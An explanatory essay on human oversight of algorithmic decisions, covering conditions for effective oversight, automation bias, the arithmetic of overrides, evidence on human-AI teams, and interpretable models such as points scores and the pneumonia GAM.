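# Human oversight of algorithmic decisions: making models understandable to experts and to the people affected

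## What it means to oversee an algorithmic decision

Welfare offices, hospitals, courts, banks and employers use algorithms to score people, rank them, or recommend what to do about them. Often the organisation also makes a person responsible for catching the algorithm's mistakes. This is called human oversight, and it means that the person monitors the system, evaluates its outputs and can intervene.

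A caseworker in a benefits office opens a claim and sees a risk score next to the file, say 78 out of 100, for the chance that the claim contains an error. She is the overseer. If she accepts the score, payment stops until an investigator has looked at the claim. If she rejects it, which is called an override, the claimant gets the money. Whether her review protects anyone depends on things her screen doesn't show, such as whether she knows what data went into the score and what happens to colleagues who reject many scores.

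Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. The algorithm used data such as age, education and work history. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, describes the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Advisers had formal authority to override the algorithm in every case, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

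### When people oversee

Oversight can start before a system scores anyone. Specialists test the system, ask what it is for and where it goes wrong, and then approve it or send it back. Once it is running, a caseworker may see the score and decide each case herself (a human in the loop). Alternatively, the system decides alone while somebody watches and steps in when something looks wrong (a human on the loop). Sometimes a person reviews a decision only because the claimant has complained.

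*Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report on a 2025 research seminar, includes a talk by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg that covers several forms of oversight. She points out that a reviewer may see every output or only a sample, and that the law may require review always or only when the affected person asks for it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but only while they are in use.

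The EDPS considers this real-time stage the most consequential because the overseer can still stop an output before it takes effect. That seems right for a single bad score, but less convincing for a fault that shows up only across many scores. If the system scores claimants from one district ten points too high, no caseworker will see the error in an individual file, and somebody has to look at thousands of scores together. Reviewing a sample afterwards can reveal the pattern, but by then the harm may have happened, and the review does not protect people outside the sample. Complaints reach even fewer cases because claimants must first know that something went wrong.

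Oversight takes different forms again for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) divides it into real-time monitoring, auditing afterwards, and steering.

### Who oversees, and what they have to understand

Most overseers are domain experts, such as doctors, caseworkers and judges, who know their field but don't need to know how the model was built. Some organisations instead use reviewers trained to spot how such systems fail.

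Caseworkers and system reviewers need different knowledge. A caseworker handling a claim has to understand what drove its score and whether the score fits the file. A reviewer who monitors the whole system has to understand its purpose and limits, including which groups it performs badly for. In practice, the caseworker needs some of this knowledge too. The EDPS recommends that training for overseers cover what the system can and cannot do, worked examples of its failures, the tools for intervening, and the goal of the review, for instance whether a missed case does more damage than a false alarm.

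Someone can know a field well without knowing how to oversee a machine that works in it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had a sample solution and 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to recheck every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They asked for a clearer explanation of their job and some information about the AI's strengths and weaknesses. The workshops were a small design exercise, so they show much more about how experts approach the task than about how many errors they catch.

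The affected person, here the claimant, does not oversee the decision in the ordinary sense, because she cannot change the score. She can appeal to somebody who can, but she needs the reasons for the decision in her case in enough detail to dispute them. She may also know the one fact that settles the matter, for example that the second salary in the file belongs to a man with the same surname. In another talk at the 2025 seminar, Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University argued that users often uncover harms that formal audits miss.

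### Four conditions for effective oversight

Among the works discussed here, the most widely used account of when oversight is effective comes from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a team of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably. They claim that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

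The first is causal power, "the power to establish a sufficient causal connection" to the thing at risk. The amount needed varies. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that recommends university applicants, it might be enough that the overseer can disregard the recommendation and report problems to the provider, the organisation that supplies the system. Pseudo-options, such as a stop button with a broken wire or a reject option in an office that ignores rejections by default, don't count as causal power.

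The overseer also needs epistemic access, which means enough knowledge of her decision situation, though not perfect knowledge. She has to know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what she can do about it and what effect that would have.

Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean that the overseer can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep removes self-control, and so can the job itself. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails, and the fault lies in the job. The EDPS restates this condition as "agency", the ability to override when appropriate, which makes it hard to distinguish from causal power. The original version is more useful because it identifies the problem when a caseworker has a working reject button but is too tired to use it reliably.

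Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. The paper gives the example of a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has the power, knowledge and self-control to oversee the system, but his oversight is worse than none. Intentions can also go wrong without malice. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. The EDPS reports that internal targets rewarded the volume of notices over their accuracy, and that many employees processed notices without proper review.

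Sterz and colleagues take the first three conditions together to constitute moral responsibility, so on their account oversight is effective when the overseer is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. A caseworker who could not have known that the score was wrong, or could not have changed it, is therefore not morally responsible for the outcome, whatever her official duties are. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading this as a legal definition. People seem to see their own position in a similar way. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than those who had such a choice. This finding is about feelings, and someone may feel uninvolved in a harm that she could have prevented.

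The account deliberately doesn't specify how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because contexts differ. The conditions are therefore better for identifying bad oversight than for certifying good oversight. The Polish advisers clearly failed them, because a ban on overrides took away their causal power and the system displayed its results in a way that made them hard to assess, which limited epistemic access. It is much harder to say when an adviser with 20 minutes per client and two days of training would have met the conditions.

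### From conditions to working arrangements

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework, developed from the 2025 seminar, that aims to help organisations put such conditions in place. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law require it. Oversight is effective if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, whereas the earlier account looks at the state of the overseer. An office can check before launch whether its caseworkers have power and information, but it can only find out afterwards whether harm went down.

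They also rank three goals of oversight by how demanding they are. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person looks for inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy, the most demanding, requires the person and the system together to do better than either would alone, so the person must also leave correct outputs in place.

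The framework separates a task layer, where the system and its users do the work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene in it. For monitoring, the framework adopts the idea of epistemic access and divides it into three requirements. The relevant signs of trouble must be available, the overseer must notice them, and she must interpret them correctly. Each requirement can fail independently. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment given the resources it requires and the time left.

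A hiring example shows how the parts fit. An AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. Poor audio causes transcription errors, more of them when English is not the applicant's first language, and the errors can pull the score down. Gaube and colleagues assign three kinds of overseer:

- A hiring manager (real-time oversight) gets a warning when audio quality or the word error rate is bad, and can ignore the score and judge the applicant herself.
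- A technician (systemic oversight) tracks scores across groups of applicants and can stop the scoring module.
- A compliance officer (compliance oversight) decides whether a reported problem is a fairness problem, and can stop the module too.

This division is sensible because the manager sees one applicant at a time, while the technician sees the pattern across applicants. But the manager both uses the score to pick candidates and oversees it. Sterz and colleagues list this double role as an inhibitor of effective oversight, because correcting an unfair score may mean inviting someone who looks weaker on paper. The newer framework gives less room to intentions in general and covers them mainly as "willingness", which doesn't rule out the racist admissions overseer, who was willing to intervene.

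The template's developers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other. Because the developers filled in the templates themselves, the exercise supports the framework as a planning aid but does not yet show that using it reduces harm.

### Relying too much and too little

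If the score of 78 is wrong because a data match attached somebody else's wages to the claim, and the caseworker accepts it, that is over-reliance. If the score is right and she overturns it because the claimant wrote a persuasive letter, that is under-reliance. Both terms describe results, so applying them requires knowing the correct answer. Agreement rates alone are therefore hard to interpret. The EDPS cites an external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in which police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure could come from officers who caught every error of a system that is right 95% of the time, or from officers who overrode one case in twenty at random.

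One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment described by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with an AI-suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting such images. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced readers were susceptible too. This counts as bias rather than missing information because they could see the image throughout. The problem persists with newer systems. Gaube and colleagues, writing in 2026 and citing work from 2025, still list undetected errors among the ways in which oversight easily fails.

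The bias is not simply laziness, since Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational to turn to other work when a system is reliable. If nothing bad happens for a while, this becomes a habit, which psychologists call learned carelessness.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than the person would, often after the person has seen it make a mistake. A caseworker shows algorithm aversion if she sees the system wrongly flag a widow in March and then discounts every high score in April, although the system still errs less often than she does. Under-reliance can also have other causes. Sterz and colleagues mention overseers in badly designed jobs who override outputs to feel needed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would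 otherwise switch the process to manual. She connected this with the workers' need to keep their skill and standing rather than with distrust.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote the classic account of what is odd about oversight in a short paper on industrial plants and flight decks. Engineers automate a process because the machine controls it better than the operator does, yet they then ask the operator to keep checking whether the machine is doing its job.

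Monitoring an automated system is harder than it looks. Laboratory studies of vigilance have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm is therefore needed to detect problems, and someone must notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

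Bainbridge argues that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" when designers use a computer because human judgement is inadequate. If they can specify a decision fully, the computer makes it faster than a person could, and takes more factors into account by more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules. She can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable overall, and it is unclear what standard she should use when human judgement was considered inadequate for the task.

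This argument applies much less to the caseworker if she learns something the system never had, because she is then doing more than repeating its calculation with less ability. She has minutes where a plant operator may have seconds, and she can telephone the claimant. If she has only the same data as the system and is less able to weigh them, the argument applies in full. She may also get less feedback than the operator, who sees the process go out of range after a bad move, while she may never find out whether a claim she approved was sound.

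Bainbridge also worried about monitors' skills. Knowledge of a process develops through use and feedback and fades without them, so the first generation of monitors relies on experience from doing the work by hand, which later generations will lack. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) makes the same point about AI, which now does the work that used to keep overseers competent. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them time on a simulator. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

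## Decide whether a human check can improve the decision

A caseworker who reviews a scoring model's decisions can make the results worse as well as better, although offices usually assume she can only improve them. She may overturn decisions that the model got right. Whether she does more good than harm depends on how accurate the model is and how well she can tell its correct decisions from its mistakes.

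### The arithmetic of a second look

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a claim contains an error. Call the model's accuracy a. The overseer's correction rate, d, is the share of the model's wrong outputs that she puts right. Her false override rate, f, is the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. Her review adds (1 − a)d correct decisions and removes af, so accuracy after review is

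a + (1 − a)d − af

and review raises accuracy only if (1 − a)d is greater than af.

Suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 claims a year and its model is right about 90% of them. The caseworkers correct 40% of the model's errors and wrongly overturn 5% of its correct outputs.

| | Claims | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model was right | 9,000 | 8,550 | 450 |
| Model was wrong | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
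| Total | 10,000 | 8,950 | 1,050 |

The caseworkers correct 400 wrong decisions but overturn 450 right ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. The model gets nine claims right for each one it gets wrong, so to improve accuracy, the caseworkers' correction rate has to be more than nine times their false override rate. If the model improved to 95%, caseworkers who still overturned 5% of its correct outputs would have to catch more than 95% of its errors. If it were much better than that, even catching every error would not make up for the correct outputs they overturned.

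On a yes-or-no question, an override is right exactly when the model was wrong, so review raises accuracy if more than half of the overrides are right. Here only 400 of 850 (47%) are. An office can estimate this share by reinvestigating a sample of overrides, but it needs cases with known answers to estimate d and f.

Accuracy weights all errors equally, but they are rarely equally harmful. Suppose each error the caseworkers correct would have done five times as much harm as each error they introduce. If an introduced error counts as one unit of harm, the caseworkers prevent 2,000 units a year and cause 450, a net reduction of 1,550 before counting the cost of their time. In this example, the check reduces total harm if a corrected error is more than 1.125 times as harmful as an introduced one.

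A ratio of five to one is plausible if caseworkers mostly correct wrongful stops, which can leave someone without rent money, and the errors they introduce are mostly overpayments, which the office can recover later. If they also stop payments that the model rightly approved, much of the advantage disappears. The office should therefore estimate the two rates separately for "stop" and "pay" outputs.

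Planners often have to guess these rates. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of case review in the US food-benefit programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that an AI system flags, and then tries 60% and 100%. When the simulated agencies combine AI flags with ordinary review, 24 jurisdictions reach the study's target at 60% and 27 at 100%. In this design, a failed correction does more damage than an error the AI doesn't flag, because a flagged case gets no ordinary review afterwards, while an unflagged case still can.

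### People and models together

Experiments on people working with AI compare their results with those of either people alone or the model alone, and confusing the two baselines can easily lead to the wrong conclusion. An office that decides claims by hand and wants to add a score should ask whether caseworkers do better with the score than without it. If the office already has a model, it should ask whether caseworkers using the model do better than the model alone.

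In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores; 0.2 is considered a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The losses were in decision tasks, where people choose among fixed options, as overseers usually do.

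When the AI did better alone than the person, adding the person reduced performance relative to the AI (g = −0.54), but when the person did better alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is similar to a caseworker deciding with a score on her screen.

In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time in each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves. That would explain the pattern, but they did not test this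 hypothesis.

The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to what will happen in any one office. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the overall loss disappears when the analysis covers only studies from 2022–23, which might have meant that newer systems had solved the problem.

Later evidence makes this unlikely. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't measure the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. The direction of the result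 is more trustworthy than its exact size, because the older review, done by hand, found the same pattern.

### How radiologists misweigh a prediction

Combining a good model with an overseer who has information the model lacks can still fail. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the predictions of CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019, and sometimes the patient's clinical history, which CheXpert never used. Most of the medical conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

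CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to those predictions but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when they ruled out a condition with high confidence and reduced it when they were uncertain, and these effects cancelled out. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average deviation from the specialists' opinion by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information to add, but they combined it poorly with the model's predictions.

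To find out how, the researchers fitted a model of belief updating to the data. It works with odds (a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4) and takes their logarithm, so that independent pieces of evidence add up:

log odds after seeing the AI = w₁ × (evidence from the AI) + w₂ × (log odds from her own reading)

An ideal reasoner gives the AI's prediction and her own reading a weight of 1 each, and counts only what the prediction adds to her reading. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same X-ray.

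Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI's prediction would multiply the odds by four if it were independent of the evidence she has already considered. If it is independent, she should move to 50%, but with the estimated weights she only gets to about 30%. If the prediction was instead based on a shadow on the image that she had already taken into account, it adds nothing and she should stay at 20%, but she still moves to about 30%.

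Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself make its help harmful, because the radiologist's assessment still moves in the right direction and never goes too far. The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice. Telling overseers to trust the model more, or to trust it less, doesn't fix this. They need to know which evidence the model has already used.

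The participants had instructions and fifty practice examples but had not used the tool for long, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether training would help. Individual results also differed from the average, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI's predictions.

### Overseers with nothing to add

The situation is worse when the overseer has no information of her own. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe such an experiment in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs). In autumn 2021, the researchers asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict other people's maths test results from short personal profiles. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and the researchers matched the two sources so that their estimates were almost identical.

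When the students had to accept the model's estimate unchanged, 66% preferred the model. That share rose by seven percentage points when they could adjust the estimate, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They adjusted estimates with large errors less often, and by smaller amounts, than estimates with small errors.

An overseer who spoils a few good outputs can still be useful if she prevents the worst errors, but these students did not prevent them. The experiment is a poor guide to what a doctor or a caseworker would do, because the students were not experts and guessing a test score is a numerical task with little at stake. However, the students who could adjust the estimates reported more confidence in their predictions, which gives an office a reason to be careful with staff surveys.

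### Dividing the cases instead

If human review improves some decisions and worsens others, an office can limit it to the cases where it helps. In the benefits office example, the model might be right in 70% of the 2,000 claims where its confidence is lowest and in 95% of the other 8,000, which still makes 1,000 errors in all. With the same correction and false override rates as before, the caseworkers gain 170 correct decisions among the low-confidence claims and lose 220 among the rest. Reviewing every claim therefore lowers accuracy from 90% to 89.5%, while reviewing only the low-confidence ones raises it to 91.7% with a fifth of the work. This assumes that caseworkers are as good at the low-confidence claims as at the rest, which an office would have to check.

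*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) develops a method for choosing which cases an AI should decide alone and which should go to a person, and tests it on fact-checking. GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities, so that about 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% really were true. If the AI alone decides on a statement with calibrated probability x, its chance of being right is the larger of x and 1 − x. In a first stage, 1,501 participants saw the AI's probability and made their own decisions, which showed how often people are right at each value of x. At each value, the decision should go to whichever is right more often, the AI alone or people who see its probability.

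At x = 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI was no better than chance. When x was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to follow the AI. They relied too much on their own information, and they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 50%. A second group of participants then tried several ways of dividing the work.

| Who decides | Correct |
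|---|---|
| People, without the AI | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI (calculated) | 73.3% |
| The AI where it is confident, people without AI help elsewhere | 74.7% |
| The AI where it is confident, people with its probability elsewhere | 74.9% |

Leaving everything to the AI worked better than having people decide every case with its help, but having people decide only the uncertain cases worked best. It also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases made almost no difference. The radiology study likewise concluded that most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone.

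Other kinds of assistance may still help people with hard cases where a bare probability does not. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, with no significant change on those it got wrong.

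The gain from dividing cases also shrinks as models improve. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from 2026, the best division would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. They based this estimate on the earlier participants' behaviour and did not rerun the experiment.

Routing by confidence has a serious weakness in a benefits office. If a data match attaches a stranger's wages to a claim, the model may flag hidden income with high confidence, and the case never reaches a caseworker. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, observes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. An office that routes cases this way should therefore also send caseworkers a random sample of the confident ones. Many laws also restrict decisions made without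 a human, which include those on claims the model handles alone.

### Green's case against relying on the overseer

Green (2022) criticizes those laws in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He collected 41 laws, bills, official guidelines and similar documents on human oversight of algorithms in the public sector. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Others are stricter. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that involve facial recognition.

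Green argues that policies requiring human review assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that most research suggests they can't do so reliably. If so, the policies make matters worse, because they reassure the public and let an agency adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend, without anyone fixing the algorithm's flaws.

He does not want to ban government algorithms or to let them run without people. He proposes that institutions take over the main burden in two stages:

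1. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency justifies in writing why it is appropriate for the decision, and gives evidence that the planned human oversight works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, whoever reviews the outputs.
2. The agency publishes the justification, and may use the algorithm only after the public has reviewed and approved it.

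Green's claim about what people can do is too broad. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people who were better than the AI at a task improved on its results, and some caseworkers have caught wrong scores in practice. But the evidence supports him most strongly when the model does better than the staff, and agencies often buy a model because they expect it to.

His second point holds even when oversight does raise accuracy. Suppose the benefits office has a model that is right in only 70% of claims. The same caseworkers, with the same two rates, would raise accuracy to 78.5%. A check helps most when the model is poor, so the office could easily cite this large gain as a reason to keep the model, even though caseworkers with no model might have reached 85%.

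Under this proposal, an agency would need to run a trial with known errors before it could write an honest justification, because it can't know its correction rate before anyone has used the system. Green also wants evidence both that oversight is effective and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The meta-analyses suggest that many systems would improve decisions but fail the oversight test. Green's rule would keep a score out of use if caseworkers rarely notice its remaining mistakes, even if it makes their decisions noticeably better on average. That would be a real loss if caseworkers make many mistakes without the score. The loss seems reasonable to accept where a mistake takes away someone's income, but harder to justify where staff can easily reverse the mistake.

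### Reasons that don't rest on accuracy

An office may want a person involved even if she makes the decisions slightly less accurate. One reason is dignity. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm, along with the philosophical argument that treating someone justly as an individual takes human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. The benefits office might knowingly accept 50 more wrong decisions in 10,000 so that somebody considers each claimant's case. But the claimant doesn't benefit if the caseworker clicks "accept" after a few seconds, so a review meant to protect dignity needs more time per case than one meant to catch errors.

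Exceptions are another reason for a human check, but they complicate the arithmetic, which assumes that every claim has a right answer. Officials who apply public policy to individuals, such as social workers and judges, have to follow the same rules for everyone and also respond to particular circumstances. Suppose a claimant misses a deadline because she is in hospital. The model correctly flags the broken rule, and the caseworker waives it. An auditor who checks outputs against the rule book would record a false override, although the caseworker was doing her job. The office has to decide which departures from the rules it wants before it measures anything. Discretion also leaves room for arbitrary or biased treatment.

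A person should also have to answer for a decision that harms someone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it. An office can't meet this condition, or those of Sterz and colleagues, just by putting a caseworker's name on the decision.

Offices can still blame the caseworker. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. The front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, and in the same way the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. Green argues that government oversight rules likewise let vendors and agencies shift accountability onto lower-level staff. In the benefits office, the caseworker who accepted the wrong score faces the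 complaint instead of the manager who bought the model and set her quota.

This worry defeats the argument from responsibility when the overseer can't realistically disagree with the model, but it is much weaker when she can. It doesn't affect the arguments from dignity and exceptions, which concern what the claimant receives. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers should be clear about what role they want a person in the loop to play. An agency could do the same in the justification that Green asks for. If it wants the caseworker to catch errors, it should report her correction and false override rates. If it wants her to hear claimants out, it should say how many minutes she has for each. If it only wants someone to answer for the system, it should name the official who decided to use the system.

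## Choose a model the expert can read, or explain one that cannot be read

A doctor needs to know which evidence a prediction is already based on, or she may count it twice, as the radiologists did with CheXpert. A hospital can try to show her this in two ways. It can use an interpretable model, whose whole calculation a person can read and follow, or it can keep a black box, a model that nobody can read, and add post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has run.

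### Points scores and rule lists

Doctors have long added up points to judge a patient's risk, and algorithms can now create such scoring systems from data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example of a score that predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again within three years. A person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses one for being 40 or older.

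| Points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, has 2 points and a risk of 73.1%, while a 45-year-old with the same record has 0 points and a risk of 26.9%. A parole officer can add up the points on paper and see what the score leaves out. It doesn't include job offers or housing, so she can consider either one without counting it twice.

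A rule list is even shorter. The expert reads it from the top and stops at the first rule that fits. Rudin's example predicts arrest within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

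The list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences. A judge may well find this unfair, but can see it and argue about it.

The algorithm behind this list looks for the one that minimises

(share of people misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule stays in only if it removes at least one percentage point of errors. Finding the best list is a hard computing problem, because the number of possible lists is enormous, but the algorithm solved this one in under a minute.

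### Models that add up curves

Points and rules change abruptly at a threshold, so a person loses a point on turning 25. A generalised additive model (GAM) uses a curve for each input instead. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. On the right, β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve that converts one input, such as age, into an amount of risk. A doctor finds the patient's age on the horizontal axis of the age curve and reads its contribution off the vertical axis.

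In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained such a model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It predicted the risk of death, so that a hospital could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The baseline risk was about 10%, which is −2.2 in log odds. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. An 86-year-old with that fever, whose other features add up to zero, has a total of −0.85, or a 30% risk of death. Without the fever, her risk would be 14%.

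Some inputs matter only in combination. Cancer, for example, raised the risk most in the youngest adults. The researchers therefore added ten terms for pairs of inputs and drew each as a coloured map. This brought the total to 56 graphs, which a doctor can look through in an afternoon. A second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms. That is too many to read through, so for each patient the researchers showed the terms that added most to the risk, largest first.

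### What the pneumonia model learned about asthma

According to the pneumonia model, asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used this model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthma patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

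Researchers had already seen this pattern in the mid-1990s, in a large project on predicting pneumonia patients' risk of death. Neural networks were the most accurate models they tried. On one dataset, the network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing scores 0.5. A less accurate model made of readable rules contained the rule that asthma lowers risk, and the researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned it too.

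The researchers could have repaired a network, for example by retraining it without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with them. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the network had learned to send them home. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

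In the 2015 model, an expert can set the asthma graph to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana and colleagues found two other suspicious graphs, which showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. The heart rate graph revealed that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because hospitals had recorded normal rates as zero.

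The asthma graph stood out because every doctor knows that asthma is dangerous. Experts reading a model are much less likely to catch a false pattern that looks plausible. Suppose a benefits office's model gives higher risk scores to claimants who move house often. Caseworkers might find that reasonable, even if the pattern exists only because investigators used to check those claimants more closely and so found more errors.

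### Letting experts edit the curves

Unlike an override, which changes one decision, an edit to a curve changes every later decision that uses it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduces GAM Changer, a tool for making such edits. A doctor selects part of a curve and drags it, flattens it or makes it rise steadily. The screen immediately shows the change in accuracy and which patients are affected. The tool also keeps a history, so users can record their reasons and undo changes.

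The team tried it on the pneumonia data. A machine learning researcher made the edits while discussing them with a physician on a video call. The researcher removed the effect of asthma, which gave asthma patients an average risk. The team called this conservative because these patients' true risk may be higher. The age curve also dropped sharply after 100, and the researcher raised it to the level for slightly younger patients. This second edit reduced overall accuracy by 0.0004. Of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool, it affected 28, mostly women, and produced false alarms for two of them.

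A physician edited another model, which predicted whether children needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician smoothed out dips where a slightly higher fever meant a lower predicted risk, but kept a sudden jump in risk at very high blood pressure. Those readings were probably errors, but the physician kept the jump because a false alarm is safer than a missed case. Wang and colleagues point out that prostate cancer screening would call for the opposite choice. Edits like these add the editor's values to the model as well as medical knowledge.

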